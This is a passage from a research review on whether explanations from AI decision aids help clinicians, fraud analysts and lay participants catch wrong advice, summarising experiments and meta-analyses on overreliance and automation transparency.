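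Ten doctors each judged ten patients and agreed with the predictions 86% of the time on average. Bergomi and colleagues don't give separate rates for right and wrong predictions in their text, but the average sets a minimum for overreliance. The doctors disagreed in 14 of their 100 judgments, and 50 of those judgments involved wrong predictions. Even if every disagreement was about a wrong prediction, the doctors still accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

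This figure can't be attributed to the explanations, because nobody judged the patients without them. It may also overstate the doctors' mistakes. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, but the two doctors who thought aloud found these cases much harder to classify, so some were probably borderline. The wrong predictions also came last, after five right ones had given the doctors a reason to trust the model.

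### Strep throat and advice that was always right

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose sore throats from photographs and symptoms. Each participant assessed four patients with the Centor score, a standard checklist that estimates the chance of strep throat, and then four others with a mock-up of an AI aid. The 39 participants who were shown feature contributions saw them in a bar chart of four signs, such as pus and enlarged tonsils.

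| Measure | Centor score (all participants) | AI with feature contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Strep cases identified | 10% | 60% |
| Healthy cases identified | 75% | 65% |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 63% |
| Trust (7-point scale) | 4.95 | 4.62 |
| Healthy cases sent for a test | 30% | 51% |

Because the aid was always right, participants' agreement with it equaled their accuracy, which rose from 42% to 63%. Trust fell significantly (p = 0.019), and participants ordered more tests for patients without strep.

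The experiment does not show that the bar chart caused the gain in accuracy, because no group saw the AI's answer alone. That answer may itself have helped, since it was a plain "positive" or "negative", while the Centor score gave even the patients with strep only an 11–17% chance of having it. Two other groups saw the aid's accuracy statistics or similar photographs instead of feature contributions, and they identified 62% of strep cases. People shown photographs agreed with the correct advice more often than people shown feature contributions (76% against 63%, p = 0.004). The experiment therefore provides some evidence about underreliance, but none about overreliance.

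In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, twenty physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's prediction and SHAP weights. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. This study also didn't test the prediction without the weights, so the prediction alone might have produced the same improvement.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

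Two experiments with fraud analysts separated the effect of explanations from the effect of the model. Both used real purchases from an online retailer whose model gives each purchase a risk score. The retailer automatically approves most purchases with low scores and declines most with high scores, and analysts review those in between.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional analysts to judge purchases, first from the transaction data alone, then with the model's score, and finally with the score and the six most influential features. These features came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an explanation method for tree-based models.

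Analysts' accuracy was 62% with the data alone, 51% with the score, and between 57% and 60% with the score and an explanation. They decided faster with the score, whether or not they had an explanation. The drop in accuracy with the score was significant at the 10% level the researchers used (p = 0.08), but the partial recovery with explanations was not.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, new purchases and a more realistic design:

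| Aspect | 2021 experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | About 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Main measure | Accuracy and error rates | Money lost through wrong decisions |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features; irrelevant features |
| Purchases per display | 200 or 300 | 500 |

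They found no added benefit from explanations. In the results below, "regret" is the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.

| Display | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases blocked | Regret | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67 s |
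| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62 s |

Regret and accuracy did not differ significantly between the score alone and any of the three real explanations. Analysts were significantly slower with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter.

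Amarasinghe and colleagues call this a drastically different conclusion from that of Jesus and colleagues, who they say attributed a significant increase in accuracy to explanations. But Jesus and colleagues state that the increase over the score alone wasn't significant. The two experiments disagree less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest about whether explanations help beyond the score alone. They differ more clearly on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second.

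### How the changes could reverse a conclusion

The share of fraud affects accuracy because analysts approve most purchases. In the first experiment, they caught 36% of frauds and blocked 16% of legitimate purchases with the data alone, compared with 27% and 10% with LIME. If half of all purchases are fraudulent, these rates give an accuracy of about 60% with the data alone and 58% with LIME. If 15% are fraudulent, they give 77% and 80%, so accuracy is higher with LIME even though the analysts' behavior is the same.

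This problem also affected the comparisons within the first experiment. Jesus and colleagues aimed for 50% fraud in every sample, but their printed rates match 92 frauds in 200 purchases (46%) in the data-only condition and 104 in 196 (53%) in the score condition. If the samples had contained equal shares of fraud, accuracy would have fallen from 60% to 53%, rather than from 62% to 51%.

The choice of measure matters because a missed fraud costs more than a blocked sale. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose,

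$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\times\text{legitimate sales blocked}+3\times\text{frauds approved}}{4\times\text{all legitimate sales}}$$

where each quantity is in dollars. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. The 4 is the sale itself plus that future business.

LIME had the highest accuracy of the seven displays and also the highest regret. In 100 purchases of equal value, 15 of them fraudulent, analysts with LIME would block 3.4 fewer legitimate purchases than analysts with the score alone but let through 1.6 more frauds. They would make fewer mistakes overall but lose more money, because the extra frauds would cost 1.6 × 3 = 4.8 times the value of a purchase, while blocking fewer legitimate purchases would save only 3.4 × 0.8 = 2.7 times that value. Approving all 100 purchases would be 85% accurate, higher than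 the analysts achieved with any display, but would give a regret of 13%, also higher than with any display.

When analysts can escalate cases, an explanation that would otherwise make them more accurate can make them faster instead. Suppose they can't decide about 6 purchases in 100. If they have to guess, they get three right, and an explanation that settles all six correctly raises accuracy by three points. If they can pass the six to a senior analyst who is always right, as the follow-up assumed, the explanation doesn't improve accuracy but saves six reviews, which Amarasinghe and colleagues counted as 600 seconds each. The score reduced escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of purchases, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved per purchase on average, if the reported times include those reviews.

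The placebos test whether the content of an explanation matters. Without them, researchers could not tell whether a benefit came from the features or from having something else to read. Analysts did about as well with random features as with real explanations, so there is no sign that the content made a difference.

These results don't rule out a moderate effect. The follow-up used more purchases but had a lower fraud rate, so there were only about 75 frauds per display, half as many as with each explanation in the first experiment. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 39% on average with the three real explanations. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 3. Analysts also worked with the score alone before they saw any explanations, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

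Both experiments measured real decisions, but neither reports overreliance. The model gave a risk score in its uncertain range instead of a recommendation, so analysts had no specific advice to accept or reject.

### Alerts judged by students

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) studied a similar job, deciding which of a model's alerts are correct. They describe the potential users as domain experts, but their 159 participants were mostly students with some knowledge of machine learning.

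In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates saw ten people whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000. They judged each classification from five features and the model's confidence, then judged it again with SHAP weights. Accuracy was 59% before and 61% after (p = 0.35). The test statistics imply a 95% interval from a loss of about 1 percentage point to a gain of 3.5, which rules out a large improvement in overall accuracy for this task. But the researchers did not report correct and false alerts separately, so a gain on one could have offset a loss on the other.

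The second experiment had 57 participants, mainly graduate students, who judged whether pupils would pass mathematics. Each participant saw SHAP weights for half the alerts. The weights again made no significant difference to accuracy, but they changed what people thought about. For one pupil, 11 of 29 participants with SHAP weights mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of 20 without the weights.

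### Preferring an explanation and deciding better with it

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared feature weights, counterfactuals and Anchors rules with 39 hospital nurses and physicians. The explanations were for five artificial patient records that a model had flagged as at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care. After each explanation, clinicians rated their agreement that it had increased their trust in the prediction, on a scale from −2 to +2. Agreement averaged 0.54 for weights, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Weights scored statistically significantly higher than each of the others, and clinicians also found them the easiest to understand.

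This is evidence about the clinicians' opinions, since they didn't decide on any treatment. They also had no known wrong prediction to catch, because an expert had confirmed that all five patients appeared to be at high risk. More trust would be harmful if it extended to wrong predictions.

Clinicians performed one task, ranking the five features that best indicated a patient's risk. They changed their rankings most after seeing weights. But the weights display included every feature from the other two explanations and averaged 5.6 features, while the others averaged 3.8 each. It also matched the task most closely, because both the display and the task were lists of important features.

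Eighteen of the 39 clinicians wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 13 of those 18 included rules. Most preferred short rules. These preferences are useful to a designer, but they aren't evidence that a combined display improves decisions.

Participants' confidence, ratings and trust did not always match their performance. According to the longer 2022 version of the follow-up paper, the fraud analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, the display with the highest regret. They also noticed that the placebo explanations were poor and rated the information much lower, yet their decisions hardly changed. In the strep throat experiment, participants became more accurate but reported less trust.

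Experts may like an explanation because it confirms what they already think. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals praised SHAP charts, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience. One interviewee would have expected a particular blood marker to be the most relevant. As with the chest X-rays, a plausible explanation can make an error harder to notice.

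### What expertise changes

Experts can reject bad advice when they know the subject well enough to recognise that the advice is bad. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, monitors and a member of the research team playing the nurse. The physicians chose doses of two drugs for patients with sepsis, then saw a recommendation from a simulated decision aid with four explanations, one of which ranked the most important features.

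Physicians said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.5. In the experiment on film genres, *d′* was between 0.5 and 0.7. However, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the physicians could compare the advice with a dose they had already chosen.

All the physicians in that experiment had explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped. Eye-tracking suggests they weren't the main reason for the rejections. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports usable recordings for 19 of the physicians. These physicians looked at the aid's screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe, mostly at the recommendation itself. Fixations on each explanation rose from 75 to 94 on average, but the sample was too small to distinguish this rise from chance. How much physicians looked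 at an explanation was unrelated to how useful they considered it.

Even poor advice can help experts. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) gave 228 critical care physicians imperfect advice on difficult cases. With simple recommendations, the physicians chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas following every recommendation would have been right only 31.8% of the time. The researchers think the advice prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments.

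In the Covid study, doctors with more years of practice tended to agree with the model more often, although this trend comes from only ten people.

An expert can also get more out of a rule than a layperson can. One of the Anchors rules in the study by Brown and colleagues included these conditions:

IF delivered oxygen is above 21% AND respiratory rate is above 20 AND heart rate is above 92, THEN high risk.

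A nurse knows that ordinary air is 21% oxygen, so the first condition means that the patient was receiving extra oxygen. If the patient had been given oxygen only as a routine precaution after an operation, the nurse would have a reason to question the prediction. A layperson would see only three numbers and couldn't make that inference. But the nurse has to read the rule to benefit from this, and the two doctors who thought aloud in the Covid study spent an average of over 30 seconds on each tree, compared with 17 seconds on the SHAP weights.

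### Small samples and very few rules

The table shows how much these studies can say about wrong advice.

| Task | Participants | Evidence on wrong advice | Rules taken from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | 220 clinicians | Up to 220 decisions per display | No |
| Covid admissions | 10 doctors | 50 judgments, with all explanations shown together | Yes |
| Sepsis doses (simulated ward) | 38 physicians | 76 decisions, with all explanations shown together | No |
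| Strep throat | 121 providers | None | No |
| Patients at high risk | 39 nurses and physicians | None; opinions and rankings of features | Yes |
| Fraud (two experiments) | The same 3 analysts | Decisions, but no yes-or-no advice | No |
| Alerts | 159 people, mostly students | Pooled with right alerts | No |

The follow-up on fraud collected about 3,500 decisions, but they came from only three analysts, who were all that were available for the job. The researchers assigned purchases to displays at random, so they could compare the displays for these three. Analysts elsewhere might use explanations quite differently.

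Only two of the eight studies included rules taken from the model. In one, doctors saw the rules alongside two other explanations before giving a single answer, and the other included no predictions known to be wrong. None of the studies therefore tested whether weights or rules help professionals catch more errors, although nurses and physicians seem to like weights somewhat more.

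## Reviews and meta-analyses

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest effect. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate the average effect more precisely. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis from the University of Bamberg, found that people made slightly more accurate decisions with explanations than with advice alone. But it did not measure whether they rejected more wrong recommendations. Reviews in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, cover a wider range of displays and reach different conclusions about how much the displays help.

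### How a meta-analysis averages experiments

Experiments use different tasks and scores, so researchers first convert the results to a common scale. The usual one is the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 6 percentage points.

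More precise results then get more weight. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect varies from one experiment to the next, and calculates the average as

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{v_i+\tau^2}$$

Here *d* is an experiment's result, *v* is that result's variance due to chance, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects.

The confidence interval around the average shows how uncertain the average is. A designer who wants to add explanations to a new aid needs a prediction interval, which is a range for the true effect in one new setting:

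$$\hat\mu\pm t\,\sqrt{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}$$

SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is close to 2 when there are many experiments. More experiments make SE smaller but don't make the settings more alike, so τ stays the same. Suppose the average effect is 0.2 and τ is 0.3. Even if thousands of experiments had established the average exactly, the prediction interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8, and explanations would do harm in about a quarter of settings.

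### Explanations compared with no aid and with advice alone

Haag found 27 suitable articles, which reported 33 studies. Participants classified things, for example mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and each group had a different kind of help. Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output and studies in which the same people used several displays, as in the Toronto experiment.

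| People with explained advice compared with | Participants | Results pooled | Average effect on accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no aid | 4,589 | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| People with advice alone | 7,706 | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The comparison with no aid helps an organisation decide whether to introduce one, but only the comparison with advice alone isolates what the explanation adds. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points, that effect is about one percentage point.

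*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues as evidence that explanations improve performance. According to Haag's meta-analysis, however, Schemmer's covered nine articles, and the gain from explanations over advice alone was small and not significant. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) is an earlier version of Haag's meta-analysis, so it does not confirm this separately.

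The interval of 0.01 to 0.16 is probably too narrow. Several of the 68 results can come from one experiment, with the same task, aid and control group. Haag divided each control group between its comparisons, which avoids counting people twice but still treats the results as independent. Three of the 27 articles also used much the same mushroom-picking task.

### The chance of harm in a new setting

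Haag's figures are enough to calculate a rough prediction interval for the effect of adding explanations to advice. About half of the variation between the 68 results came from real differences between settings rather than chance. If the results were about equally precise, τ is about 0.22 and the interval runs from −0.35 to 0.53. Explanations would then lower accuracy in about a third of settings, even though the average effect is positive.

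Much of this variation comes from five extreme results. Without them, the average is 0.10 and the same method gives a prediction interval of −0.09 to 0.29, so any harm would probably be slight. But a designer can't know in advance whether a new aid will be another extreme case, and removing results because they are extreme understates how much results in the field vary.

### Larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias

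Haag also rated how likely each study's methods were to distort its result. Common problems were missing details about how researchers had assigned people to groups, and the exclusion of participants after assignment. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The reported benefit of explanations over advice alone was larger where the risk was higher:

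| Risk of bias | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

The differences between these groups were statistically significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall average falls to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15). Haag concludes that the true contribution of explanations is probably smaller than 0.09.

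This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is thin because only four studies had a high risk. Those four may also have used tasks for which explanations really are more useful. For the studies that raised some concerns, the paper gives a p-value of 0.02 and an interval that includes zero. These are inconsistent, so at least one of them must be wrong. In the comparison with no aid, the low-risk studies instead had the higher average, 0.62 compared with 0.37 for those with some concerns, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

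Studies that find no benefit may also go unpublished, which would inflate the average. Haag tested for this by checking whether small studies reported unusually large effects, and found no sign that they did.

### Explanation type and the missing rules

Haag sorted the explanations into three types and compared each with advice alone:

| Type | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
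| Examples | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Counterfactuals, including rules | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

Only feature weights had a significant effect, but the differences between the three types were not significant (p = 0.49), so explanation type alone did not account for the variation in results. This is only weak evidence that the types are equally good, however, because a rough interval for the advantage of feature weights over counterfactuals runs from −0.12 to 0.38.

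Haag suggests that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type. This is consistent with the simulation tests on wine and mushrooms, in which feature weights did better on some tasks and decision trees on others. But the meta-analysis did not measure fit, so it can't test the idea.

The analysis has even less evidence on decision rules, which only two of its 27 articles tested. Alufaisan and colleagues ran experiments on reoffending and income, and van der Waa and colleagues ran one on insulin. Haag grouped these rules with counterfactuals as their logical opposite, because an anchor rule describes changes that would not reverse the recommendation. The two differ enough in use that their average doesn't estimate the effect of either one.

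Haag's search terms included "anchor" but not "rule" or "decision tree", so the search may have missed other studies of decision rules. Silva and colleagues' experiment on everyday questions compared feature weights with a decision tree, but Haag used only its results for weights and counterfactuals. The meta-analysis therefore contains no direct comparison of weights with rules, and its finding about explanation type doesn't show that the two work equally well.

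### Reviews of automation transparency

Human factors researchers have studied a broader idea, automation transparency, which means showing people what an automated system is doing and why. A transparent display might explain how the system works, show its confidence or show the raw data behind its prediction. The systems studied include mission planners for uncrewed vehicles as well as machine-learning aids.

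Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, covered 81 studies and reported large benefits. Short, whose thesis Wickens co-advised, gives these average effects:

| Measure | Overall | Routine work | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
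| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The reduction in errors is about ten times as large as the gain in accuracy that Haag found for explanations over advice alone. The content of the displays may explain part of the gap, because raw data, unlike LIME weights and Anchors rules, can give an operator new evidence about the right answer. For example, a forecaster who sees the measurements behind a snowfall prediction can notice when the prediction doesn't match them.

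The figures for failures come closest to measuring correct rejection, but they are hard to interpret. People depended more on the automation when it was failing, which should have led to more errors, yet errors fell. The two averages may come from different studies. "Failure" can also mean that a system has stopped working and a person has to take over, which doesn't require recognising bad advice.

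Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. In an analysis of ten comparable studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The slides in which Rajabiyazdi presented this work also describe how the two meta-analyses differed:

| | Sargent and colleagues | Rajabiyazdi |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 81 | 46 eligible, ten of them in the analysis above |
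| Change to the display | Any introduction or increase of transparency | One, two or more added types of information, analysed separately |
| Outcomes | Trust, dependence, workload, awareness of the situation and performance | Task performance only |

Rajabiyazdi objects to pooling all the studies because the average may not apply to any particular display. Adding a confidence score to a bare recommendation differs from adding raw data, a forecast and an explanation together. Rajabiyazdi therefore included only randomised experiments and sorted them by how many types of information the more transparent display added. This makes the average easier to interpret but leaves few studies to calculate it from.

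With ten studies, a real benefit could easily fail to reach significance. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.6 and each study had a standard error of 0.3, the confidence interval would extend about 0.5 on either side of the average, so an average benefit of 0.4 would not be significant. An average of 0.99 would be significant, so the small number of studies probably isn't the only reason the two meta-analyses disagree. They also included different studies and measured different things.

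Neither result establishes whether transparency helps. In the slides, Rajabiyazdi lists publication bias and study quality as still to be assessed. The ten studies are also too few to show where transparency works best. When Rajabiyazdi grouped them by the number of tasks participants had to handle, the groups contained only two, two and six studies.

Reviews that don't calculate an average also reach cautious conclusions. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe and colleagues, found a general trend towards benefits, but results varied with the task and the type of system. Short adds that several experiments found no gain in accuracy from more transparency, but none reported a significant loss.

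Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers that tested explanations of machine-learning models with people. Explanations made people feel they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on tests of their understanding. Only about a fifth of the papers measured how well people and the model performed together.

### Why better accuracy can hide more missed errors

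Haag's meta-analysis pooled the share of decisions that were correct, which combines decisions about right and wrong recommendations. On a question with two answers, if the aid is right a share *p* of the time, then

change in accuracy = *p* × (change in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − *p*) × (change in acceptance of wrong advice)

Suppose the aid is right 80% of the time and a display raises accuracy by two percentage points. Very different changes in behavior could produce that gain:

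| Acceptance of right advice | Acceptance of wrong advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| +5 points | +10 points | 4 − 2 = +2 points |
| +2.5 points | No change | 2 − 0 = +2 points |
| No change | −10 points | 0 + 2 = +2 points |

A meta-analysis of accuracy would show the same benefit for both rows, although operators miss more errors than before in the top row and catch more in the bottom row.

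The loan dashboard tested by He and colleagues produced the pattern in the top row. Haag describes an experiment by Chiaburu and colleagues in which examples helped people identify wild bees more accurately, but people also tended to trust the aid blindly. In another of the pooled experiments, by Buçinca and colleagues, examples helped people judging the fat content of meals to detect the aid's errors. Both experiments count as improvements in accuracy, but only the one on meals suggests that examples made people better at catching wrong recommendations.

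To recover the effect on wrong advice from the pooled average, a researcher would also need each aid's accuracy and at least one of the two acceptance rates. Haag could not even test whether the aid's accuracy influenced the results, because too few studies reported suitable figures or the figures varied too little.

A more useful meta-analysis would pool acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Its estimate for wrong advice would be much noisier, because most experiments include few wrong recommendations. It would need about nine experiments with the size and precision of the Toronto one to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct rejection from 50% to 60%, even if the true effect were the same in every experiment. If the true log odds ratios varied across experiments with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would need about 14.

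## Changes to the display or the procedure that have been tested

People catch more wrong advice when it is easy to check or when they have to think before accepting it. The clearest success came from an artificial maze task, where one display made the aid's mistakes obvious. Procedures that delay or hide the advice also reduced overreliance, but they seem to have made people slightly less accurate when the advice was right. In simulated missions with uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, fuller displays mostly helped people accept correct advice.

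### Making an answer cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice about effort. People weigh the effort of solving the problem or checking the explanation against the mistakes this would avoid, and accept the advice if the effort doesn't seem worthwhile. On this account, many explanations failed to reduce overreliance because checking them was about as much work as doing the task.

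A simplified formula, which is not in the paper, shows when an explanation should matter. Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong and *B* the value of avoiding a mistake. Let *s* be the effort of solving the problem alone and *e* the effort of checking the explanation, in the same units as *B*. If checking always leads to the right answer, it is worth *qB* on average, and an explanation changes what people do only when

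$$e<qB<s$$

If *s* is below *qB*, people will work out the answer anyway. If *e* is above *qB*, they will accept the advice without checking the explanation. With a 50-cent reward, a check is worth 10 cents if the advice is wrong 20% of the time and one cent if it is wrong 2% of the time, so people have less reason to check a more reliable aid.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people on Prolific. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated aid that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the recommended exit. When the advice was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

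| Change | Size of maze | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added to the advice | 10 × 10 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path added to the advice | 25 × 25 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path added to the advice | 50 × 50 | Lower |
| Written path ("left, up, right…") added to the advice | All three | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path that turns blue after crossing a wall | 50 × 50 | 0% |
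| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of one cent | 50 × 50 | Lower |

The highlighted path also improved overall accuracy in the largest mazes, so people can't have lost more accuracy when the advice was right than they gained when it was wrong. In a further study, participants could accept lower pay in return for an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits, out of 100, for a highlighted path than for a written explanation.

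These results fit the account but don't establish that the path helped more in harder mazes. If the printed coefficients are in log odds, as seems likely, the odds of accepting wrong advice in the largest mazes were 5.7 times as high without the path (95% interval 2.4 to 16). The odds ratio for medium mazes was 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0), so the benefit there could have been just as large. For the smallest mazes, the interval was wide (0.2 to 8.8), so the data only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that the path made no difference.

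The 0% result comes from only 15 people, so as many as 18% of people might still accept some wrong advice with the blue path. A more basic problem is that software that can detect when a path crosses a wall could discard that path and look for another, and most aids have no such test of their own answers.

### Whether an explanation lets people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It compares solving a maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a route through a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can follow a highlighted route and see whether it crosses a wall.

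The same format can let people verify a recommendation in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify an answer about where Albert Einstein was born. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because the critic may admire the special effects but dislike the film.

Whether an explanation lets people check an answer also depends on the question. A valid path to one exit proves that the exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to every exit to judge which is nearest. The need for evidence about each possible answer may also be why contrastive explanations looked promising in the hydraulic plant.

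Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanations let people verify the aid's advice, and in all five, people working with the aid did better than either the people or the aid alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, advice with a confidence score and no explanation helped as much. Fok and Weld made the classification themselves, after the results were known. Their standard is also demanding, because a display could help people catch errors even if people using it did no better than the aid alone.

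A loan officer cannot completely verify a recommendation about a loan. Fok and Weld describe two applicants with identical files, one of whom repays while the other defaults. No explanation based on those files could show the officer which applicant will repay. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether a person accepts the aid's advice when the aid is *expected* to do better than that person would. An explanation could still help the officer check that the facts are correct and that the aid has followed the bank's policy.

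### Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting substitute that had less. A simulated aid identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanations gave the reduction in carbohydrate and the similarity in flavor for each suggested substitute.

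In one procedure, people saw the advice only if they clicked a button. In another, they gave an answer, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. The comparison groups saw explained advice immediately or had no aid. The table shows how well people chose which ingredient to remove. The figures for right advice are calculated from the printed averages.

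| Outcome | No aid | Advice shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the advice was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Requiring people to think first increased correct answers by 19 points when the advice was wrong and reduced them by about 5 points when it was right. With effects of that size, the procedures would raise overall accuracy only if the aid was right less than about 80% of the time. With a more accurate aid, they would be worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice did more harm than rejecting right advice. People who had to think first still did much worse when the advice was wrong than people who had no aid.

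Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three procedures. Participants rated the system as more complex when they had to think first, and people who trusted the aid less tended to do better when its advice was wrong.

The researchers also conclude that these procedures mainly benefit people with a high need for cognition. This is true of their strictest measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the advice was wrong, success rose from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the second increase was not significant. But both groups improved at identifying the ingredient to remove, by 21 points among people with a high need for cognition and 17 points among the others.

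### Few people noticed an instruction in the explanation

People asked for a first answer may still not read the explanation that follows. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues analysed 283 people's predictions of whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants answered once before seeing the aid's advice and once after. The advice was right for 11 of the students. Some participants saw only the advice, while others also saw feature weights, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a written description.

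For one student, the researchers hid in the explanation an instruction to choose the opposite of the aid's advice, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

The hidden instruction probably exaggerates the problem, because it appeared with the easiest case and everyone who saw it had already given the answer that the aid then recommended. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their second answer when the aid agreed with their first. This is a sensible way to save time, but if the operator and the aid make the same mistake, the operator has little reason to read further and the error goes undetected. When the aid agreed with them, people changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases.

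When the aid disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones somewhat, but their final accuracy was 72.3%, about the same as if they had accepted every recommendation.

Longer explanations held people's attention longer and were more persuasive. People spent four times as long on their second answer with written weights as with no explanation. Participants without experience of AI who saw the written version switched to right advice 76.7% of the time and to wrong advice 73.3% of the time. The results for written descriptions and bar charts came from a later round with a different model, so the format may not explain all of the difference from the other groups.

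### Reasons stated as facts about the mission

A display can also give the reasons for a recommendation as facts that people can compare with the situation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested such a display with 131 students. In each of 200 missions, students chose between two vehicles by travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. A map showed conditions such as rain and their effect on each vehicle. An aid recommended one of the two vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

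The simpler display showed how important each of the three criteria was. The fuller one also graphed the aid's score for each vehicle, with symbols for the conditions included in the score and the amount each condition added or subtracted. If the aid had left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph, so a student could find the error by comparing the two.

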